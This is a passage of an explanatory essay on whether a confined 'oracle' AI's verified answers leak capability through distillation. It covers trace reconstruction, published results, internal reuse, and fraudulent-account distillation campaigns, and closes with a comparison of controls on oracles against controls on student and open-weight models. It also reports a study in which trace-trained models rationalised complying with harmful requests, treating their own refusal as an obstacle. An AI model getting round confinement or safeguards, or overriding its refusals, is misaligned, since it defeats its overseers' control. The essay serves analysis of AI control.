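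Gu and colleagues first use a simple tool to delete commands that have no effect. A 7-billion-parameter model then suggests shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process repeats from the shortest proof so far. They trained the model through expert iteration on its own successful attempts, without human examples of simplification. On miniF2F, the system cut the average proof from 334 tokens to 75. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it cut the average from 1,468 to 811. It also shortened four long Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%.

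Gu and colleagues then trained the same base model on two sets of proofs for identical problems. The original proofs averaged 147 tokens and the shortened ones 85. The model trained on the shortened proofs scored about 2% better on miniF2F. They call these experiments preliminary, and the difference is small, but there was no sign that shortening made the proofs less useful. An operator who shortens an oracle's proofs might even make them slightly better training data.

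Shortening could do more damage if it removed the argument as well as the clutter. ProofOptimizer sometimes replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check that was shorter but much slower to run. A student that imitates those proofs would learn less mathematics, just as it would from `decide`. Nobody in this experiment tried to make the proofs uninformative, so it is still unknown how much a determined operator could remove.

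### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

Shortening a reasoning trace has a different effect. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers and had two other models rewrite them much more briefly. They then trained students on the full traces, the rewritten traces or the answers alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy of students trained with LoRA on one teacher's data.

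| Student | Full traces | Rewritten at 14% of length | Rewritten at 9% of length | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces did best in every comparison, with both teachers, and answers alone did worst. But traces rewritten to a tenth of their original length still gave students most of the accuracy. For the smaller students, the rewritten traces also worked better than full traces cut off at the same length, so the benefit came from the content as well as the amount of text.

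The answers-only students were also unstable. When the researchers trained all the parameters of the largest one instead of using LoRA, its accuracy fell to 55.0%, and it almost always kept writing until it reached the length limit. Because the model was failing to stop, this result is weak evidence about how much an answer can teach. The tests also included many multiple-choice questions on medicine and general knowledge. Reasoning probably matters more for hard proofs, where the gap could be wider.

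OpenAI compared training on reasoning traces with training on summaries, using a much stronger teacher. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents the result as a reason to protect its models' exact reasoning. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) gives the design and the scores. A teacher of the same class as OpenAI's model Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same model, and one learned from the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that users normally see, while the other learned from the exact traces. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the first student's data also included the final answers.

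OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The scores below are percentages, and the budget is the amount of output a student could use for reasoning.

| Test | Budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
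| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | Largest | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after | Small | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | Largest | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The full traces gave a clear advantage at the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. One likely reason is that the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Griot and colleagues similarly found that students trained on full traces wrote much longer reasoning.

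OpenAI concluded that a large supply of exact traces can teach skills beyond the original tasks, even if those tasks were legitimate. The results support this, since the teacher's security work was defensive and ExploitBench tests attacks. Withholding the traces left the student trained on summaries less capable, but it still improved a great deal with practice. After only light reinforcement learning, it scored higher on both tests than the student trained on traces had before reinforcement learning.

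Neither account reports the score of a student trained on final answers alone, which is the comparison needed for a confined oracle, or the score of the untrained student. These figures therefore don't show how much the summaries themselves taught. An operator who released no summaries would presumably give away less. But a student can learn the structure of long reasoning, which mattered so much in the experiments with wrong answers, from any open reasoning model. The oracle's answers would then only need to supply what the open model lacks.

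### Working backwards from the answer

The strongest reply to an operator who hides the reasoning is that a student may be able to reconstruct it. Explaining a known answer is often much easier than finding it. Let *x* be a question, *y* its correct answer and *r* a piece of reasoning. By Bayes' rule,

$P(r \mid x, y) = P(r \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, r)}{P(y \mid x)}$.

If a model reaches the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, then $P(y \mid x) = 0.001$. Learning the answer would make any reasoning that reliably leads to it 1,000 times more probable. A real model that reads the answer in its prompt only approximates this calculation, but the formula shows why knowing the answer helps so much.

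STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner") put this idea to use in 2022. Zelikman and colleagues had a model reason through a set of questions and kept the reasoning that reached the right answer. For each question it got wrong, they showed the model the correct answer and asked it to write reasoning that led there, a step they called rationalisation. They then removed the answer from the prompt, so the training data looked as if the model had solved the problem unaided. They fine-tuned the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the process. STaR is a form of expert iteration that can also learn from questions the model fails to answer. Hints serve a similar purpose in reinforcement learning.

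Reasoning written to fit a known answer can be as faulty as Gemma's solution to the course problem, which also reached the right answer. A model that knows the answer to the colouring problem is 4 could write that there are two colours and 2² = 4. For three colours, the same reasoning gives 2³ = 8 or 3² = 9, but the answer is 13.

In 2025, the company Sakana AI trained models specifically to write useful explanations, which it called reinforcement-learned teachers. The teacher receives both the question and its solution, so it doesn't have to solve anything. It writes an explanation, a student model reads it, and the teacher's reward depends on

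$\log P_{\text{student}}(\text{solution} \mid \text{question}, \text{explanation})$,

which is higher when the explanation makes the solution more probable to the student. A teacher could cheat by simply repeating the solution, so the reward also favours explanations that the student would find plausible after seeing only the question. Under this scheme, a good teacher need not be a good solver. A developer with an oracle's answers could therefore try to train a modest model to explain them.

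In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) fit the reasoning even more closely to the student. Their method, ReDiST, starts with four attempts by the student at each question. If the best attempt reaches the right answer, a second model improves its reasoning. If not, the second model uses the verified answer to repair the attempt. An unchanged copy of the student then reads the candidates, and the method keeps the one that makes that copy most confident of the right answer. The student then trains on the selected reasoning and the answer.

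The test used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. The table shows the percentage of questions for which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student gave exactly the right answer. All the training used MuSiQue, so the other two columns show whether the student could apply what it learned to similar tests.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
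| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| STaR-style rationalisation | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Training on answers alone helped the student a lot on MuSiQue but slightly hurt it on the other two tests. The student seems to have learned to do well on one test without learning a method it could use on others. Rationalisation did worse than answers alone on MuSiQue but about 13 points better on 2Wiki. ReDiST did best on all three tests. None of the training questions included reasoning from a stronger system's hidden trace, though ReDiST's second model did supply some outside help.

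Reconstruction can also work on the output of commercial models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that approximate reconstructions of hidden reasoning can give a student much of the benefit of the original traces.

How well this would work with an oracle depends on how much of the solution the answer contains. MuSiQue's passages contain all the necessary facts, so a model given the answer can usually find a path to it. Telling a model that a famous conjecture is true gives it almost no help in proving it, and any reasoning it writes will probably have a gap where the hard part should be. A formal proof fills that gap, so the model only has to explain why somebody might choose each step. This is much easier than discovering the steps, though the explanation may differ greatly from how the oracle found them.

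## When verified answers add little

Most of the experiments described so far used problems that a student model could learn from. An oracle's answers might be less useful. A defender of the confinement scheme can argue that many checked answers teach nothing, that weak students cannot absorb a strong system's solutions, that skill in mathematics may not spread to other abilities, and that developers can make comparable data themselves. Some evidence supports each argument.

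### Answers that anyone can make backwards

Factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can make a number with known factors by multiplying two primes, as in 89 × 97 = 8,633. A laptop can produce such examples in bulk, even with primes hundreds of digits long. If an oracle factors products of random primes, its answers are indistinguishable from examples made this way and add nothing to a training set.

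*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) used the same asymmetry to show that some rules are too hard to learn from examples. In RSA encryption, the recipient publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*. The sender encrypts a message *x* by computing $x^e$ and taking the remainder after division by *N*. With the toy key *N* = 33 and *e* = 3, the message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each one gives her an example of decryption, such as "31 becomes 4".

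Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient algorithm could break RSA if it learned from these examples to guess the last binary digit of a message slightly better than chance. They proved a similar result for factoring a class of numbers called Blum integers. The recipient uses a short rule to decrypt messages, but if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn that rule from examples.

The same reasoning applies to an oracle. If training on its factorizations taught a student to factor large numbers, training on factorizations we made ourselves would too, and nobody would need the oracle. Models can learn to factor small numbers from examples. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained a model purely on examples and got it to factor numbers of up to 68 bits, or about 20 digits. The previous record for a learned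 method was 56 bits. Ordinary factoring algorithms still do this with less computation, and RSA keys usually have 2,048 bits.

This defence applies only to the factors themselves. If the oracle discovered a fast factoring algorithm and its operator released the code, a student could learn the method, and anyone could run it.

Integration is an intermediate case. Finding the integral of a function can be very hard, but differentiation is mechanical. The derivative of *x* sin *x* is sin *x* + *x* cos *x*, so differentiating the first expression produces an integration problem whose answer is already known. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, made 40 million problems by differentiating random functions and trained a small model on them. Allowed 50 candidate answers per problem, the model solved 99.7% of new problems made the same way. On a sample of 500, it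 solved 99.6%, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem.

This training data required no solver, which helps the defender, but problems made backwards differ from the ones people usually want to solve. The average problem in this data was more than three times as long as its answer, so the model learned to give answers shorter than the problems. Lample and Charton also generated random functions and had algebra software integrate them, which produced short problems with long answers. The model solved only 27.5% of these and failed on simple functions such as *x*⁵ sin *x*.

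Another method, based on integration by parts, produced more varied problems without a solver and raised the score to 56.1%. Adding the solver's solutions to the training data raised it to 94.3%. The solver therefore improved the results substantially, even though the researchers could make unlimited data without it. A model trained only on the solver's solutions could also integrate some functions that the solver could not.

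*Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that Lample and Charton's training and test problems were far too similar, which casts doubt on the near-perfect scores. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes better ways to make problems backwards. One method starts with an expression whose coefficients are unknown and uses a standard integration algorithm to find values that make it integrable.

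A few answers from a real solver may still be worth having. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) is about functions that prove a physical system is stable. There is no general method for finding these functions, but researchers can choose one first and then construct a system that it fits. Models trained on these backward examples solved 73% to 75% of one set of problems made the ordinary way, by starting with a system and solving for its function. They did especially well after the researchers added a small number of ordinary examples to the training data. An oracle could supply ordinary examples for problems that existing solvers can't handle.

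An answer is therefore most valuable for training if it is hard to generate by working backwards, follows a pattern the student can learn, and is not one the student could find through its own search. The table applies these conditions to a few cases.

| Answer | Hard to generate backwards? | Learnable pattern? | Beyond the student's search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a product of two large random primes | No | Apparently not | Yes |
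| Integral of a textbook function | Partly | Yes | Usually not |
| Proof of an easy exercise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof of a hard lemma in a familiar field | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A program can also generate theorems backwards, by applying the rules of logic to known facts and recording the results. Most of these theorems would interest nobody, and a student trained on them might do as badly on real problems as Lample and Charton's model did on *x*⁵ sin *x*. It is much harder to work backwards to a proof of a particular statement that somebody cares about. People would want an oracle mainly for such statements, so the factoring argument applies to only a small part of its likely output.

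### Students that cannot absorb the solutions

A student can also be too weak to learn from a good solution. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long reasoning traces with short solutions, both from 32-billion-parameter teachers. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives the students' average scores in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

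| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and a weak teacher, while the largest gained nearly 14 points from long traces. Size was not the only factor, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. Missing knowledge may be part of the problem. Training on one long trace for every four short solutions raised the 3-billion-parameter student to 45.9%, better than either kind alone.

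Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated these experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and also tested the students before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse, whichever teacher it learned from, so the original comparison mostly showed which teacher did less harm. They also point out that Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, which discarded those that only the stronger teacher had solved.

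They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and trained the students on every correct solution from each teacher. With teachers of 72 and 14 billion parameters, training consistently helped on 11 tasks. On eight of those, the smallest students showed some sign of learning better from the weaker teacher. In the comparison of long traces with short solutions, the same pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. When one teacher was much more capable than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. These were mostly single training runs with small test sets, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

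Kajitsuka and colleagues found that a stronger teacher helped mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. The quality of its reasoning mattered less. When they removed the problems that only one teacher could solve, the students got worse. An oracle would supply solutions to such problems.

Some methods also work around a student's limits. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) trains the teacher to write correct solutions that a particular student can learn from, and describes earlier work that put a medium-sized model between teacher and student. An oracle's operator has no reason to train it as a teacher, but an outsider could have a medium-sized model rewrite the oracle's proofs in simpler steps. The rewriting can introduce errors, but Lean would catch them in formal proofs.

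The limits in these experiments mostly affected student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. A dangerous model would probably be far larger, so these limits offer little protection. They would offer more if even the best public models were too weak to learn from an oracle's proofs, but none of these experiments comes close to testing that.

### Does skill in mathematics spread?

A student model that becomes better at mathematics might still be no better at anything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere.

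They then trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using only mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct reasoning traces from a larger model, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning guided only by the answers. Both improved greatly in mathematics. But the copy that imitated traces got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the other got better at programming and no worse at following instructions.

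Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, attribute much of the poor result for imitation to short training. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with verified reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, this model too had improved little outside mathematics and scored worse on some tests. After eight passes, it had improved at programming, science and following instructions. Its scores on several tests fell before they rose, so a researcher who stopped early would have seen only the decline.

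The table gives percentage scores from both experiments. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The two groups measured scores somewhat differently, so the meaningful comparisons are within each experiment.

| Experiment and training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues: none | 13.0 | 29.7 | 42.6 | 69.2 |
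| Imitation of traces | 52.0 | 21.9 | 55.9 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 40.6 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Ren and colleagues: none | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Full traces, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Final solutions only, eight passes | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Traces from the Countdown puzzle, eight passes | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The last two rows favour the defender. When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the step-by-step final solutions, the gains in mathematics and programming almost disappeared. An operator who releases only finished solutions may therefore give away little general ability. Training on traces from Countdown produced much larger gains, although the puzzle contains almost no mathematical knowledge. Ren and colleagues conclude that the student picks up habits such as checking its work and abandoning a failed approach,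 which it could also learn from an open reasoning model.

Another result supports the objection. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 51.7% on LiveCodeBench after seeing 2,500 examples eight times each, and 45.4% after seeing 20,000 examples once. Even a small release from an oracle could therefore support a lot of training, at least if it included reasoning.

Training on traces also made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after producing rationalizations such as "for educational purposes". Such rationalizations appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on traces, 31.0% after training on final solutions and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model trained to persist through obstacles may treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

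The gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics carry over well to programming, but less well to conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems with checked answers. Its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. On AlpacaEval, which compares conversational answers, it scored 29.9%, while a copy trained on ordinary conversations, with another model rating its responses, scored 61.2%.

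The copy trained on conversations also scored 82.3% on HumanEval and nearly matched the other copy on a standard mathematics test, with 79.2% against 79.8%, although it had never seen a reference answer. Most of the gain in mathematics also appeared with only 1,000 training problems. This suggests the training mainly drew out abilities the model already had, which is one side of the dispute over what reinforcement learning can add. If so, developers can get these gains more cheaply than by using an oracle. Checked answers had the clearest advantage on the hardest problems, the AIME exams, where the copy trained on them scored 14.3% and the other scored 11.7%.

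Training on mathematics may still help models in other fields more than training on other checkable subjects does. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed levels of accuracy for models trained in one field and tested in another. Training on mathematics transferred best, with gains in every other field tested, whereas training on database queries slightly hurt performance in mathematics.

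The best reply to the defender, which does not depend on any of these points, is that a student model that converses badly could still help its owner build a better model without the same weakness. AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, and many of its results are easy to score, such as a faster program or a lower training loss. This reply is more convincing for verified code than for formal proofs, since few AI researchers spend much of their time proving theorems in Lean. Research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, which no checker can score.

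### What developers would have had anyway

An oracle deserves credit only for what it adds to the data that developers can produce themselves. Let *S*(*D*) be the score of a student trained on data *D*, and let *O* be the oracle's answers. The oracle's marginal contribution is

$S(D \cup O) - S(D)$,

where *D* must include the data that the developer would have produced or collected over the same period without the oracle. If *D* includes only what the developer has today, the calculation gives the oracle credit for gains that would have happened anyway.

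Counting examples is a poor way to estimate how much verified answers add. Suppose an oracle's operator releases 10,000 new proofs of different theorems. That equals only about 0.15% of the 6.86 million proofs in OProofs, or 0.56% of its 1.77 million statements. But only 4.8% of those statements, or about 85,000, are at graduate level. If all the oracle's theorems are at that level, the release equals about 12% of the graduate-level statements in OProofs.

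The release could also contain all the available examples of some kinds of problem. On PutnamBench, the larger *OProver* model solved 11.3% of problems with 32 attempts at each. A corpus built mostly from proofs that open provers found contains few proofs of problems like the other 88.7%. If no public prover can prove any of the oracle's 10,000 theorems, the corpus has no prover-made proofs of them, and more rounds of the same loop might not produce any.

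Cost gives a better estimate. The table uses the earlier price of ten cents per attempt and divides the 10,000 theorems into three invented groups by how often a developer's own prover would succeed.

| Theorems | Success rate per attempt | Cost per proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 in 100 | $10 | $60,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $1 billion |

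More than half of the proofs are worth almost nothing to this developer, who could find them for $60,000. The hardest tenth accounts for nearly all of the cost, but those proofs are worth less than a billion dollars as training data, because nobody would pay that much for them and they may be too hard for the student to learn from. The 3,000 theorems in the middle could be the most useful, since they are expensive to prove but the student may be able to learn from them. In that case, the oracle saves the developer about $3 million.

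A developer could learn more from a direct test than from these calculations. It could train one copy of a student model on its own data and a second copy on the same data plus the oracle's proofs, with the same number of training steps. A third copy could get 10,000 extra proofs from the developer's own prover, to show whether any improvement comes from the oracle or just from having more proofs. The test problems should come from a separate source, so that the second copy doesn't do better just because it is familiar with the oracle's style.

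The benefit would depend on the developer. A leading company whose unreleased models can already prove most of the 10,000 theorems would gain very little, and such companies are probably closest to building dangerous systems. A group with a weaker prover and less money would gain more, but only until an open prover could prove the same theorems cheaply. If that took six months, the oracle would have given the group a head start of about six months.

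## How the answers reach less controlled models

An oracle's answers give an outside group a head start only if it can get them. The objection's fourth premise is that the oracle's restrictions do not apply to the student. Answers could reach an unrestricted student through the developer's own training data, through publication, or through customers who pay to ask questions. Companies have published results from unreleased models, and Anthropic has accused competitors of collecting its commercial model's replies. Reuse inside a company is harder for outsiders to see. None of these cases involved a strictly confined oracle, so they are better evidence of what developers want and can do than of how much such an oracle would leak.

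### The developer's own next model

A developer can train on its own model's output without anyone's permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading companies routinely distil their models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers. The objection concerns whether they also train on the output of models they withhold from the public.

Anthropic has come closest to confirming this. In August 2026 it disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system stronger than Claude Mythos 5, its top model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company's staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that it had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic had earlier described Claude Mythos Preview in almost the same words, when only selected customers had access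 to it.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) interprets "data generation" to mean that researchers use Model 2 to generate training data. That is the most likely reading, though the phrase could also cover test questions. Neither article identifies which models learned from the data or how much of it had passed a check. Later public models probably train on some of it, because there is little point in making training data and not using it.

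A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to sell has a strong incentive to use it internally, because it has already paid to build the model and internal use is one of the few ways left to profit from it. Staff can ask the questions that would help the next model most, keep the reasoning traces and failed attempts, and have the model grade other models' work. A strictly confined oracle would give them much less, but they would still see every answer first. Even if they left published answers out of the next training set, their competitors could still use those answers.

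Competition adds to the pressure. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence if it kept advancing internally while its rivals slowed down. Hidden traits also seem to pass most easily from teacher to student when both share the same base model, and a developer's next model may share the oracle's.

SiliconANGLE reports that, as of August 2026, Anthropic believed all its internal uses of AI together had sped up its AI development, but had not doubled the pace from before AI began to help. Anthropic was less confident of this than in earlier reports because its best internal tests were barely keeping up with the models.

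Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the oracle scheme, because an automatic evaluator scores everything it produces. Language models propose changes to a program, and the system builds on earlier versions to find better ones. It found a way to place 593 equal spheres in 11-dimensional space so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Like the colouring in the earlier puzzle, this arrangement is a certificate. A checker can confirm that the spheres don't overlap by measuring the distances between all 175,528 pairs of centres.

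Novikov and colleagues call it "a natural next step" to distil what language models achieve with AlphaEvolve into the next generation of base models. They expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. This would be expert iteration on the scale of a whole company, but they only proposed it. Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists synthetic data generation among the fields the system has helped advance, but does not mention training Gemini, Google's main language model, on AlphaEvolve's solutions.

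A checked answer can also strengthen a model that never trains on it. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices (big tables of numbers), which chips do in blocks called tiles. Tile size affects the speed of the calculation but not its result. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made one important routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

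Outsiders can benefit in the same way. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, and Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. An operator who kept an oracle's code out of every training set would still pass on gains like these by letting people run that code.

### Published results from unreleased models

Publication makes answers available to every developer, and companies now publish on a large scale. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a public repository of results from an internal model that it was still working to release. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) put the number of papers at 722. OpenAI also provided Lean versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computation used, and statistics on how many problems it had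 attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

OpenAI's August release covered only ten problems. Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without solving.

The number of published results rose from ten to more than 700 in about two months. That is still far fewer than the 6.86 million proofs in OProofs, but research proofs can be much longer than solutions to school exercises. If half of the 722 papers came with Lean proofs of 2,000 steps each, they would supply about 720,000 proof steps, compared with the 43,000 that OptProver's developers extracted from two textbooks. However, training on those textbook steps made the student model worse, so a large supply doesn't guarantee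 a gain.

In early December OpenAI added its disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture to the repository. The conjecture claims that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Two spaces match continuously if some map pairs up their points and is continuous in both directions. For a smooth match, the map must also be smooth in both directions. For example, *y* = *x*³ matches two number lines continuously but not smoothly, because the graph of its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The lines still match smoothly through a different map, *y* = *x*. A counterexample to the conjecture is a space that matches the sphere continuously but has no smooth match with it.

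OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof that at least one such counterexample exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead paper and the Lean proof use different arguments. The paper distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere using Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof counts mathematical objects called monopoles. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the standard axioms and has no gaps. The proof does not cover further results in the papers, such as the existence of infinitely many of these "exotic" spheres. The operator of a strictly confined oracle would have released only the Lean proof. OpenAI also published the written arguments, which a student could probably learn more from.

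People began to build on the release almost immediately. Morrison (2026), who had helped develop some of the mathematics behind the lead paper, wanted a Lean proof of its argument too. Morrison set up a repository with a plan that divides the work into separate items, and in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* invited readers to "point your AIs at this repository" and fill them in. This work is not itself training, but if the project succeeds, it will produce many checked proofs that are much smaller than the original theorem, and so closer to what an ordinary student can learn from.

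Nobody is known to have trained a model on the Poincaré proof, which has only just appeared, but someone very likely will. Developers collect public papers and code in bulk, and *FormalML* has already turned existing Lean projects into training problems. Outsiders may never know whether a model was trained on the proof, because they can rarely tell which documents a company used. Operators can withhold results they consider dangerous, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with recent findings in cryptography, but they have no reason to withhold most pure mathematics.

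### Answers that customers collect

Unlike readers of published proofs, customers of a commercial model can choose the questions it answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using this access to copy the abilities of its model Claude. It said the companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The table gives Anthropic's figures.

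| Company | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by Claude, and replies on sensitive subjects that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently cared a lot about having the strongest available source.

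Most of this data differed from a stream of verified answers because Claude's replies did not come with proofs, though a buyer could test any code they contained. DeepSeek even had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, distillers may also want tens of thousands of new tasks for their models to practise on. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, which a confined oracle's operator would presumably withhold.

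People disagree about how much such data helps and what is wrong with collecting it. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it published no comparison of their models with and without the data. It also competes with the companies and uses the accusation to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over what counts as standard industry practice. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation, which suggests that the US government regards it as a security problem as well as a commercial one.

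The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples in its own R1 experiment, yet Ren and colleagues obtained large gains from 20,480 traces. Exchanges in which Claude grades an answer also help in a different way from those that provide an example to imitate.

An AI agent may need many exchanges to finish a single programming task, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may contain far fewer than 13 million complete solutions. At 50 exchanges per task, they would cover 260,000 tasks. Each company's gain is the difference between its model and the one it would have built without Claude, and only the company can estimate that.

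These campaigns strongly suggest that developers will go to some trouble to get a stronger model's output. They are weak evidence about a confined oracle, because its operator would not normally let strangers question it. If an operator did sell verified answers to customers' own questions, a modest number of answers aimed at a student model's weak points might be more useful than a large collection of published proofs.

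### What "less controlled" means

The controls on a confined oracle are the arrangements around it that determine who can ask it questions, what a checker lets out and who can switch it off. A student model trained on the oracle's answers does not inherit these controls. The table compares an oracle with two kinds of model that might learn from it.

| | Confined oracle | Developer's next public model | Model with downloadable weights |
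|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask questions | People its operator approves | Customers | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| What it can output | Answers that a checker accepts | Whatever its safeguards allow | Almost anything |
| Who can withdraw it | Its operator | Its developer | Nobody, once copies have spread |

Developers of commercial models train them to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate programs that look for misuse. A student model cannot acquire those programs by training on answers. It could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a collection of Lean proofs contains none. Anthropic thinks models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep safeguards against helping people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

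Anthropic gives no test results for that prediction, but it has some support. Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematical traces made models more compliant with harmful requests. Bare proofs may do less damage, since training on final solutions alone led to fewer rationalizations. A student model's owner can also add safeguards. A large AI company would probably do so before releasing its next model, but that model would still have far more users than the oracle and could discuss far more subjects.

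Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, removes most of the remaining control over it. A company that only sells access can watch for misuse, correct faults or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests. This matters for the distillation campaigns because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published the weights of major models. Anthropic warns that the risk multiplies when companies do this with distilled models, because dangerous abilities can then spread beyond any one government's control.

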